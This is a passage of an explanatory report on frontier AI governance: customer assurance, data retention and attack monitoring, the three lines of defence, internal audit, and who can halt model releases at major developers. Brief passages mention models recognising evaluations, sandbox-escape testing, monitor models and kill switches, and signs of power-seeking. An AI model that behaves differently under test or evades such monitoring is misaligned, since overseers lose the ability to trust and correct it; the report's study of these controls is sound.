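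These trials are good at finding ordinary mistakes but poor at finding rare or deliberate misbehaviour. A trial of a few hundred documents will probably miss a fault that appears once in 100,000 uses. The developer's own tests have limits too. Anthropic warned in its draft prospectus that models may recognise an evaluation, which it called a "significant limitation" on its ability to assess their safety (quoted in Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). A customer running a short trial is even less able to assess safety, which is one reason to ask for evidence from independent testers as well.

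### An illustrative example: 60 people selling to a bank

The company, the bank and all the figures in this example are invented. The company has 60 employees and sells a tool that reads commercial loan files and drafts summaries for credit officers. The tool runs on a large lab's model, which the company accesses through a cloud provider. The company has one security lead, one lawyer and no assurance or policy department. A mid-sized American bank wants to buy the tool and sends its requests over two months.

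| What the bank asks for | Who answers | What the company can show | Where the evidence is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| A security questionnaire with 240 questions | The security lead, helped by an engineer | Written policies, a summary of an outside hacking test, and answers from earlier sales | Most answers are the company's own account |
| A SOC 2 Type II report | The security lead, under a confidentiality agreement | A report covering January to June | It leaves out the lab and the cloud provider, and for the months since June there is only a letter from management |
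| An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The chief technology officer | No certificate, only a list of known AI risks and the person handling each | No outsider has checked the list |
| Information about the underlying model | The product manager | The lab's public system card | The lab tested its model without the company's instructions and document search |
| Proof that the summaries are accurate | Two engineers, working with the bank's credit staff | A trial on 400 closed loan files | The results hold for that type of file and that version of the model |
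| Terms on training, storage and deletion of data | The lawyer | The company's contracts with the lab and the cloud provider | The company cannot safely promise more than those two suppliers have promised |
| Liability, insurance and a right to audit | The lawyer and the finance director | A $5 million cyber insurance policy and an offer to open its own records | The company cannot open the lab's records |

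The trial is the most informative item. In 14 of the 400 files (3.5%), the summary contains a serious mistake, usually about a condition attached to the loan. The bank decides it can still use the tool if an officer checks every such condition against the original document. It adds that check to its procedures and asks for 30 days' notice of any model change so that it can rerun the 400 files.

The security lead spends far more time on this sale than anyone else, although the trial found the fault that could have cost the bank money. The company could reuse the security lead's work by keeping a shared file of approved answers and evidence for the next customer. It has little influence over the lab, however. A small company that builds on a lab's model depends on the lab for the most important facts about that model, so the lab's data terms limit what the small company can sell.

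### When privacy conflicts with monitoring

That dependence became a practical problem in June 2026, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and required 30 days' data retention. Many business customers had negotiated zero data retention, under which the supplier does not store prompts or responses after processing them. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, written for corporate buyers, noted that the rule overrode these agreements and applied even to customers who reached the model through another company's cloud. Consumers saw no change because Anthropic already kept their conversations, according to one of its support pages.

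Anthropic's reason was safety. A skilled attacker can split an operation into many harmless-looking requests across several sessions and accounts. An automated check that reads each request and then discards it will miss the pattern, so the developer needs to store requests for a while and compare them. Stored traffic also helps reveal stolen logins, which are a danger to customers. Anthropic said it did not want the data for training.

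Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, quotes Anthropic's admission that its data retention policy would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". Anthropic also saw a risk to its business, especially if competitors did not adopt a similar policy. Competitors did not, and Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* dates OpenAI's own zero-retention offer to August. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that Anthropic backed away from its rule after businesses complained that they could not use its best models with sensitive information.

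The replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, keeps the 30-day period but changes where the data is stored. More than 100 customers helped design it, along with a group whose members include the security chiefs of the largest US banks. Prompts and responses can stay in the customer's own cloud account, under encryption keys that the customer holds. The cloud provider runs Anthropic's software, which periodically scans them for signs of a serious attack. If it finds any, the customer gets an alert with details of the conversations and decides what to do. Anthropic also gets an alert but, according to Metz, cannot open the related data. In Anthropic's announcement, Wells Fargo says the bank keeps custody of its data while Anthropic operates the detection.

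The design meets most of the objections, but Anthropic's staff can no longer read a suspicious exchange to see whether an alert is real. The customer makes the first decision about the alert, which is a problem if the attacker works there. An attack that runs through several customers' accounts may also be harder to piece together, because each company's records are now stored separately.

Anthropic announced the scheme on September 1 and began an early rollout on November 23. Until the scheme was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with no retention, so for nearly three months Anthropic did without a safeguard it had called necessary in June. OpenAI is testing a more private arrangement, in which even OpenAI could not see prompts while its systems process them. If buyers come to expect that, developers will need other ways to detect slow, scattered attacks.

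### How much assurance affects sales

The retention dispute is better evidence of what buyers will pay for than most companies' statements. Anthropic reversed a safety policy in less than three months and built a free product so that its business customers could accept a weaker policy. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that more than 11,900 Anthropic customers brought in at least $100,000 each in the year to September 2026, up from more than 950 a year earlier. The retention rule was in force for less than four months of that year, so the rise is weak evidence of the rule's effect.

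Quarterly growth slowed to 45% in the third quarter. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's share prospectus, lists the retention problem among the likely causes, and Anthropic discusses that problem in the prospectus itself. The other causes listed are a run of unpopular Opus models, a strong rival from OpenAI and perhaps the season. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much each contributed.

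Wang and Soni quote Anthropic's broader belief, stated in its prospectus, that building reliable, trustworthy and secure AI is a shared responsibility and "that the market will reward it". They also report that Anthropic called the returns on its safety investments unclear and did not disclose how much it spends on them. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has judged the document's accuracy. Investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, which gives its factual claims some weight, but a company's belief about future rewards is hard to prove false.

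Both positions can be true if "safety" covers two different things. Buyers reward measures that protect them, such as private storage or warnings about stolen employee logins, but may resist inconvenient measures that mainly protect other people. The success of a secure product therefore does not show that buyers will pay for research into catastrophic risks.

### Government buyers and the Pentagon dispute

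Government departments ask for many of the same things as banks, but government-wide rules set some of their terms. A US agency that buys a cloud service generally relies on FedRAMP, a federal programme in which an assessor checks the service against a common set of security controls. In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget added rules for buying AI. Contracts must bar a supplier from using an agency's non-public data to train commercial models without explicit consent, and agencies must avoid terms that tie them to one supplier. A companion memo requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI, such as a system that helps decide who receives a benefit, before using it and to monitor it afterwards.

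OMB issued another memo in December 2025, on large language models. It told agencies to require models that are accurate and politically neutral, and to collect documents from the supplier, including its acceptable use policy and a model or system card. The card a lab publishes is therefore also a procurement document.

An acceptable use policy lists what customers may not do with a model, and the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was about such restrictions. The OMB memos do not apply to national security systems, so the limits on military use depended on what the two sides could agree on. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would include mass surveillance inside the United States and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon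 designated it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products could endanger national security.

The government's argument has some force, because an elected government answers to courts and voters for how it uses its tools, and a military cannot easily plan around a product whose seller may object in the middle of an operation. But a developer knows where its model is unreliable, and it may have good reason to refuse some uses that the law does not yet forbid. Testing or certification would not have settled the disagreement, which was over who decides how the model can be used.

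The courts have disagreed about the penalty. Nolan reports that a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, ruling that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its right to free speech. In September, a divided panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the supply-chain designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

The dispute has also affected buyers outside defence. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that some customers might delay or abandon purchases, or demand extra protection in their contracts. Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) adds that the company listed the June export controls, which led to the Fable 5 shutdown, as the kind of action that could happen again. A bank whose loan tool stopped working for more than two weeks would have found no warning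 in a SOC 2 report. Its best protection would have been the exit plan that European rules require for critical services, with a second model tested and ready to use.

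## How is responsibility for risk divided inside the firm?

Requests from regulators and buyers usually reach a developer's lawyers, security staff and salespeople, few of whom can change the model. Others have to manage the risk itself, and they could be anyone from researchers and product managers to the compliance department and the board. If nobody settles who is responsible, two teams can each assume that the other is handling a risk. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, calls this a gap in risk coverage. Banks and aviation companies commonly use the three lines model to try to prevent such gaps.

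### The three lines model

The Institute of Internal Auditors, an international professional body, published the best-known version of the three lines model in 2013 and revised it in 2020. The first line is the people who build and ship the product, and they are responsible for its risks. That responsibility starts with the senior researcher leading a project at a research lab, or the manager of a particular product at a large technology company, and passes up through their managers to the executive in charge of research or products. Schuett advises against splitting the final responsibility between two executives because that dilutes it. If a chatbot might help somebody make a nerve agent, the builders have to test for that ability, add safeguards and tell the board how much risk remains.

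Risk, legal and compliance staff form the second line. They support the builders by writing policies, explaining the law and training staff, and they check the builders' work by tracking figures such as the number of incidents and objecting when a safeguard looks too weak. Their most senior member is often a chief risk officer. A lawyer who only advises on whether a release is legal belongs to the second line, but one who is responsible for making it legal belongs to the first line, because that lawyer manages the risk alongside the builders.

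Internal audit, the third line, tests the work of the first two lines and reports to the board of directors, usually to its audit committee. Directors from outside the company work part-time and depend heavily on what the executives tell them. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) explains how internal audit helps as a second source of information. The chief risk officer tells the board how large the risk is, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that account, for instance by reporting flaws in the method for measuring the risk. Outside auditors and regulators provide a further check.

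In this scheme, "internal audit" means a department that can report directly to the board. People also use the phrase for any check by a company's own staff, which can mislead. Engineers who attack a colleague's model to find its weaknesses do useful work, but if they answer to the head of research, they are not internal audit in the sense that matters to a board.

The model spread quickly after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when bank regulators began to recommend it. In a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. Popularity is weak evidence that the model works, and Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The evidence for internal audit alone is a little better. In a survey covering 37 multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall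 in risk than managers of unaudited units, but the sample was small and the survey measured only perceptions.

Critics of the model say that several layers of checking can give everyone a false sense of security. Monitoring staff may also see only what the builders choose to show them, and may lack the skill to challenge it. These problems could easily arise at an AI developer, where the people who understand an AI system best are usually those who trained it.

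### How the EU Code divides the work

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code of Practice contains a similar division. Signatories commit to define who is responsible for these risks at every level of the company, and to describe the arrangement in the framework they send to the AI Office. The Code names four responsibilities and says who should hold each one:

| Responsibility | Who holds it | Closest match in the three lines model | Lighter version for smaller firms |
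|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight of how the company assesses and reduces risk | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or another suitable independent body | The board, which sits above the lines | Mainly one member of the board |
| Ownership of the risks, including the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products, and the managers below them | First line | None |
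| Support and monitoring, including risk assessments | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or products | Second line | At least one executive, with no repeat of the ban on running research or products |
| Assurance to the board that the arrangements are adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with an audit team or equivalent and outside help as appropriate | Third line, plus outside auditors | The board reviews the arrangements itself from time to time |

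A signatory that follows this pattern, as appropriate to the risks of its models, is presumed to have met the commitment. It can choose another arrangement that suits its structure, but then the presumption does not apply.

The strictest part is probably the ban on one executive both monitoring a risk and running the business that creates it. An executive whose success depends on launch dates has little incentive to report that a launch is unsafe. The assurance duty is looser because the Code's list of company levels includes internal audit only "if available", so a signatory without an audit department is not automatically in breach.

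This looseness matters more because the Code also departs from the usual scheme. In Schuett's account of that scheme, the builders assess the risk and the monitoring staff challenge them. The Code instead lists "conducting risk assessments" among the monitoring executive's duties. If the monitoring staff produce the assessment themselves, internal audit may be the only group inside the company that can challenge it independently.

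Staff also need the resources to do these jobs, so signatories' boards and executives must oversee the allocation of people, money, information and computing power. A monitoring team, for example, needs computing power to rerun a test it doubts. Under the Code, signatories should also have a healthy risk culture. The signs it lists include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and no retaliation against workers who take well-founded concerns to the authorities.

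OpenAI's governance framework briefly describes how the company divides this responsibility. The board of its Irish subsidiary oversees systemic risk for EU purposes, and "ongoing legal and compliance reviews" check that the risk management staff follow the framework. Legal and compliance reviewers normally belong to the monitoring group. The framework names no internal audit function, so outsiders cannot tell from it who checks the reviewers.

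American developers have since promised something close to the full scheme. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it at the White House on September 29, 2026. Each company is to have controls on its models, an internal team that tests whether the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from both. The accord does not describe a separate monitoring group between the builders and the auditors, set any penalty, or specify what the committee should do when an auditor finds a serious problem.

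### One risk, three lines

The risk that a model will help with cyberattacks illustrates how firms divide responsibility. OpenAI's governance framework sorts models into three tiers of cyber ability. A tier 2 model removes bottlenecks for small groups of attackers, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A tier 3 model, equipped with tools, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help. The example below uses OpenAI's tiers, but its developer and events are invented.

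The research lead, the product manager and the head of research all own the risk from a new model. The research lead's team tests the model on simulated company networks and places it in tier 2. The product manager adds a classifier that blocks requests to attack real systems, and limits the version without the classifier to vetted security firms. The head of research accepts the remaining risk.

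A risk team that reports to an executive with no products to ship wrote the rules for the test before it began. The team notices from the results that the model had one attempt at each task and no hacking tools, although the rules require ten attempts and a standard set of tools. The team asks for a rerun. The model does much better but stays in tier 2, and the product manager has to strengthen the classifier before launch. Afterwards the risk team tracks how many requests the classifier blocks and how long staff take to look at each alert.

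Six months later, internal auditors review the company's last four releases. They compare the version that staff tested with the version that customers received, without repeating the tests. They then pick 50 alerts and trace what happened to each. They find that one model had further training after its cyber test, and that alerts that arrived on a Saturday waited until Monday. The auditors report both findings to the board committee, along with the dates by which the responsible managers have promised a fix.

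Without a clear owner, the risk team can still report that the classifier is weak, but the researchers may think fixing it is the product manager's job, and the product manager may be waiting for a better model. Without the risk team, the builders choose and mark their own test, so they accept the one-attempt result and release the weaker classifier. Without internal audit, the rules look sound, and slow weekend responses barely affect the average response time because few alerts arrive then. An attacker may be the first to discover the delay. The board would have had no warning, since all its information came from the executives who set up the system.

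In practice, the people who train models are now responsible for this risk, as well as those who sell them. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run (a form of training by trial and reward) while it strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) attributes some of the later changes to a July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on a sandbox alone to contain a highly capable model. It now monitors most uses of its frontier models and trains them without live internet access.

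A firm can have several layers of technical protection without dividing responsibility for them, because one team could build the sandbox, write the monitor and judge how well both work. OpenAI continually has groups of its strongest models try to break out of the training system, which is a demanding test of the sandbox. The test gives the board less independent assurance if the staff who run it and report the results answer to the people who built the system.

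### A design for internal audit

In 2025, Gomez and colleagues described what an audit department at a frontier developer might look like, partly to help companies meet the Code's assurance duty. A chief audit executive, who answers to the board, would plan audits for roughly the next 12 months, starting from the company's largest risks, and the board would approve the plan.

The audits would cover the model, the systems around it and the company's decision-making. For the model, auditors would check whether tests for dangerous abilities accurately measure what it can do, and whether classifiers hold up under attack. These audits give the most direct evidence of danger, but they need scarce specialists, can delay a release and go out of date quickly as people find new jailbreaks. For the surrounding systems, auditors would check who can access the model weights, whether logs capture misuse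 and whether staff can contain an incident. Ordinary IT auditors already have many of the skills for this work. They could show that the company would notice a jailbreak, but not how often jailbreaks succeed.

Governance audits would check whether the right people made each release decision with the right information, and whether the company kept its published safety commitments. They are the cheapest of the three kinds of audit because they rely mainly on interviews and documents, but they are also the easiest to pass with good paperwork. Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, had risk registers and incident policies in 2017 when attackers exploited a known flaw that it had not fixed. Gomez and colleagues therefore see most value in combining the three kinds, despite the cost.

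The company could employ the auditors, hire an outside firm, or combine the two. Its own staff know how the teams work and can see secret material without sending it elsewhere, but outsiders may feel that the company is checking its own work. An outside firm can start sooner and looks more independent, but it needs access to extremely dangerous files and may hope to sell consultancy to the same client. Gomez and colleagues think that a permanent chief audit executive who brings in specialists gives the most flexibility. The specialists need not see everything. When METR reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it relied mainly on answers to a detailed list of assumptions and did not inspect most of the sensitive evidence. Employees who move into audit from a safety team should wait before auditing controls they helped to design.

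An annual audit is the usual standard for high-risk areas in other industries. Frontier developers release a major model about every 110 days, according to a 2024 figure cited by Gomez and colleagues, so a year-old finding may describe a model three releases back. Gomez and colleagues suggest keeping the annual cycle for governance, checking the most dangerous areas more often, and running quick reviews of six to eight weeks after an incident or other unexpected change. Automated checks could monitor the logs continuously. More frequent audits take up safety staff's time, since they have to answer the auditors' questions on top of their own work.

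The value of an audit depends on what the auditors can see. They can judge from policies and procedures whether a rule is sensible, but they need interviews and incident records to learn whether anybody follows it. Gomez and colleagues point to Boeing, where audits after the 737 MAX accidents found that staff had systematically failed to follow documented procedures. To judge the model itself, auditors need test results, logs and sometimes access to the model, which a company can provide in a secure room or for a limited time. If the company refuses, the auditors should state that they can offer only limited assurance.

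### The case for internal audit, and its limits

Schuett makes the fullest argument that frontier developers need an internal audit department. Part of the argument is that the people who evaluate a model during training are often the people who built it, and they may play down a worrying result without meaning to. Pausing until safeguards are ready is also so expensive that everyone involved has a strong reason to decide that they are ready. Auditors could ask which abilities nobody tested, sit in on the meetings where staff interpret the scores, and check whether the company is following its safety framework.

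Internal auditors could also obtain information that managers may not pass on. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him then lost their seats. Some of them reportedly felt that Altman had withheld important information. Schuett does not claim that an audit department would have changed the outcome, but uses the case to show how much can depend on what a board knows. Staff could also take concerns to auditors. For example, an engineer who sees signs that a model is seeking power, and whose manager wants to release it anyway, could tell someone outside the manager's control without taking sensitive material out of the company.

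Outside auditors could do some of internal auditors' work, but Schuett argues that they lack context, that companies may withhold information about unfinished research, and that each visit gives only a snapshot. On this view, internal and outside auditors complement each other, as they do in the three lines model.

Schuett concedes that auditors take up senior researchers' time and may delay a launch. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and Schuett thinks an audit would probably have found flaws in some of the methods and added weeks or months. The delay might have been good for the public and even for OpenAI, since rushed launches can be expensive, but it is hard to persuade a company of this when a rival is about to release something. Audit departments also depend on their staff, and few candidates know both auditing and AI. A company can train auditors in AI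 or AI governance staff in auditing, and Schuett suggests doing some of each.

Capture by management looks like the most serious of the three problems. Senior executives often find informal ways to influence auditors who are independent on paper. Money and time can reduce the friction and the shortage of skills, but a captured audit department does harm, because its reports lead the board to trust numbers that nobody has really tested. To counter this, Schuett proposes adding outside auditors, independent red teams and ethics boards.

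Schuett concludes that the benefits outweigh these limits and calls internal audit an "obvious first step". The argument relies on analogy with other industries, and no established method exists yet for auditing a frontier developer. It is still fairly strong, because many developers would otherwise have no one whose main job is to check whether the safety procedures work.

### Covering the roles in a small company

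A company with a few dozen employees is too small to staff three departments. Schuett suggests that research labs without a risk or audit team could assign each of those duties to at least one person. The European Commission also accepts less from smaller signatories to the Code, as the table above shows. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, but they warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years. Some of those may come from small firms. A small team's model can be as useful to attackers as a large team's, so a 60-person lab with a tier 2 model would be wise to keep its monitor separate from its builders, even though the lighter version does not explicitly say so.

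The invented company that sells loan summaries to a bank has no duty under the Code, because it does not train such a model, but it can use the same idea. The product manager would own the risk that a summary leaves out a loan condition. The security lead would monitor that risk and block each new model version until engineers had rerun the bank's 400 test files. Because the security lead also runs the company's security controls, somebody else has to monitor those, perhaps the lawyer with a written checklist. For the audit, the company could hire an outsider for a week or two each year to report directly to a non-executive director. Its SOC 2 auditor would not fill this role.

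The arrangement can change as the company grows. Gomez and colleagues describe how Monzo, a British online bank, relied entirely on an outside provider for internal audit in 2018, later split the work between the provider and its own staff, and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

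## Who can delay or stop a model release?

Under the three lines model, the executives who own an AI model's risk usually also decide whether to release it. Large developers that publish their procedures leave that decision to senior people inside the company, acting alone or as a council. The procedures differ in whose agreement those people need, who can overrule them, and who hears about the decision early enough to object.

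### OpenAI

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group studies the test results and recommends the safeguards a model needs. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive picks, then accepts or rejects the recommendation. But the Preparedness Framework gives the group final approval of the threat models, which describe how a model could contribute to severe harm and shape what staff test for. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's law sets a far lower threshold for catastrophic risk.

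At OpenAI, the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees release decisions. *Openai independent safety board stop model releases*, a 2024 news report, quotes OpenAI's statement that the committee, along with the full board, can delay a release until the company has dealt with safety concerns. The report also notes that the committee's members sat on the main board, which left their independence unclear.

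The committee's position grew stronger in October 2025, when OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, agreed not to oppose the change on terms that placed the committee under the Foundation. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, joined the Foundation's board but not the company's. Under the terms, the committee can order safeguards, up to halting a release, even when the company's own thresholds would allow the release. This power appears to be the strongest that any body outside management holds over a single release at a large American developer.

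The committee still relies on executives for most of its information, and the terms of the agreement may change. Fortune (2026) quotes a sceptic who would not be surprised if OpenAI struggled to go public at a good price because of its structure and asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement.

In November 2026 OpenAI said it divides a model's life into research, use by its own staff, and release to customers, and requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. Staff use carries its own danger because employees can connect the model to Slack, code and internal systems. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI accepts that its new safety cases will slow releases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

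Some of these checks work automatically. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes Control Room, a central service that tracks every research job by an identifier. The software running a model must get permission from Control Room before it produces output, and permission is denied if someone has stopped the job. Jobs in which the model acts as an agent also need an approved safety case. A stop can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores earlier permissions. If Control Room fails, frontier research stops until it recovers. During frontier training, a second model monitors the first and can stop the job without a manager's approval. The Safety Advisory Group, by contrast, cannot hold back a finished model if leadership disagrees.

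As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have replaced its 2025 Preparedness Framework. In May, OpenAI (2026) said the framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. It was still in use in August, when OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra, then an upcoming model, might reach the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. At that level, the framework calls for OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified matching safeguards. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should need structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI is working on a framework to turn that into rules.

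### Anthropic's release decision

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, in force since July 8, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide together whether development and deployment can go ahead. Their main document is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Specialists inside the company draft it, colleagues look for gaps and weak methods, and the two officers then judge whether the assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects most of the directors, receive the decision, the report and the internal criticism afterwards.

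Most releases fall between two Risk Reports. If a new public model is significantly more capable than those Anthropic has already analysed, the company must publish a separate analysis of its risks. The officer must also approve "relevant" development and deployment decisions, so on paper a release that raises these risks needs the agreement of both the officer and the chief executive. The policy has no rule for a disagreement between them. The first two officers, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, were both co-founders. A co-founder has enough standing to argue with the chief executive, but an officer who owns a large stake in the company is hardly a disinterested check.

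A marginal-risk argument is the claim that Anthropic's models add relatively little danger because competitors' models already create so much. If this argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. Only in this case does the trust vote directly on going ahead. The requirement makes sense because a company in a race will be tempted to use this argument, and the policy now commits Anthropic to delay mainly in certain situations that depend on its rivals. However, the chief executive and the officer oversee the document that shows how heavily the company relied on the argument, and they could present the argument as a minor consideration.

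The trust gained further powers in April 2026 with version 3.2. It can request an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report, it approves the reviewers, and Anthropic must brief it regularly. A review gives the trust information that does not come from management, but it is slow. The reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them for public comments within 30 days, by which time customers may have been using the model for a month. Anthropic hopes eventually to have the outside review finished before the board and the trust look at the report.

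The board also has a safety and risk committee. *Who controls powerful AI?*, an October Reuters report in The Standard, names its members as Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The board supervises management and could order it to hold a model back, although the scaling policy does not ordinarily require the board's consent.

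### The trust and the founders' vote

Anthropic set up the trust because the legal form of a public benefit corporation seemed too weak on its own. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this form lets directors balance the public interest against profit but makes them answerable only to shareholders. The trust has five seats for people with no financial stake in the company, and the trustees choose their own successors. In late October 2026 it had four trustees: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

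The trust owns the only Class T share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders jointly own the only Class F share. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors. Neither share gives its owners any right to profits. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, adds that public investors split the other 49.9% however many shares they buy. If most of the founders cannot agree on a vote, the Class F votes are divided in the same proportions as the public's. The Class F share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

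The founders' 50.1% does not outweigh the trust's choice of directors, because the two powers apply to different votes. Suppose the trustees believed that Anthropic was about to release a dangerous model. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the prospectus denies them any authority over daily management or strategy. They also cannot dismiss Amodei themselves. They could urge the directors they elected to step in, and replace any who refused. The new majority could then order the company to wait, or appoint another chief executive. The founders could not use their 50.1% to reinstate the replaced directors. But this process could take weeks, and after a release the company could not easily recall a model's weights or undo its effects.

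A trust with the right to elect most of a company's directors may still lack a majority if a seat is empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the company's board in early October, shortly before it went public. Four of the seven seats belonged to the trust, but one had been empty since May, which left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders. If the board had split along those lines over a release, Amodei, as chief executive, could have broken the tie, provided that he had no conflict of interest.

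Shareholders can also overrule the trust, though it is hard to establish exactly how. Anthropic says a failsafe lets a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that outsiders therefore could not tell whether the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Fortune described the same feature in June 2026 as a "kill switch". loops found no such mechanism in the company's charter, which requires the trustees' consent to convert the trust's share into ordinary stock. loops concluded that the mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

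Mowshowitz gives a more specific reading of the October prospectus, in which the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders hold Class E stock, which votes only on certain limited matters, presumably including this one. If he is right, the founders cannot remove this check without the support of their staff. That is a better safeguard than a vote of outside investors would be, since many employees joined because of the company's stated mission. But employees also own stock, so if the trust blocked a lucrative model, they would have to weigh that mission against their own financial gain.

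Because the trust controls the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from the requirement to have an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, who is the chief executive's sister, on that committee.

### Other developers

Google DeepMind comes closest to giving an internal safety body a veto. Under its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches one of the listed danger thresholds can be generally released only after a corporate governance body accepts the safety case. The February 2025 edition gives three examples of such bodies, two councils at Google DeepMind and one at Google. Their members work for the company.

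Microsoft's framework leaves the final decision to the executive officers responsible for its AI governance, or to their delegates, and places the process under board oversight and independent internal audit. Meta's 2025 framework describes a leadership team that can ask for more tests, demand more safeguards or approve the release. At Amazon, senior leaders review a report on the safeguards as part of a go/no-go decision. xAI's August 2025 framework assigns "risk owners" to areas such as weapons and cyberattacks, and allows for shutting a system down in an emergency, but does not identify who approves a launch.

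The Chinese developer Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish a safety framework, but METR's December 2025 list of twelve companies with frameworks included no Chinese firms. The Chinese state has a more visible role in releases. A company offering a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register with the authorities, so they can delay a chatbot's launch.

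| Company | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can override | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | Safety and Security Committee; the board | The committee, through its oversight |
| Anthropic | Internal specialists and reviewers | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and trust if a marginal-risk argument is important | The board; the trust indirectly, by changing directors | Board and trust, after the decision; at least 200 employees see the full Risk Report |
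| Google DeepMind | Staff who write the safety case | A governance council | Not specified | Authorities, if a model poses a serious unmitigated risk to the public |
| Microsoft | Staff who assess the model | Executive officers for AI governance, or delegates | The board, through its general oversight | Internal audit and the board, through their oversight roles |
| Meta | Research and product teams, with other reviewers | A leadership team | Not specified | Not specified |
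| Amazon | Model developers, through evaluation reports | Senior leadership | Not specified | Not specified |
| xAI | Risk owners | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Z.ai | No published framework found | No published framework found | Chinese regulators, for covered public services | Chinese regulators, for covered public services |

Governments outside China have fewer routine powers to stop a launch. The European Commission can restrict a model that breaks the AI Act, and the US government used export controls to force Anthropic's Fable 5 offline in June 2026, but neither approves models in advance. Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill that would go further. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, wrote that the aim is to let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards, relying on an independent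 evaluator's assessment (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). OpenAI's leaders have proposed that companies prove they have adequate safeguards each time their models pass an agreed level of ability. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they left open who would enforce this.

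### How staff can raise an alarm

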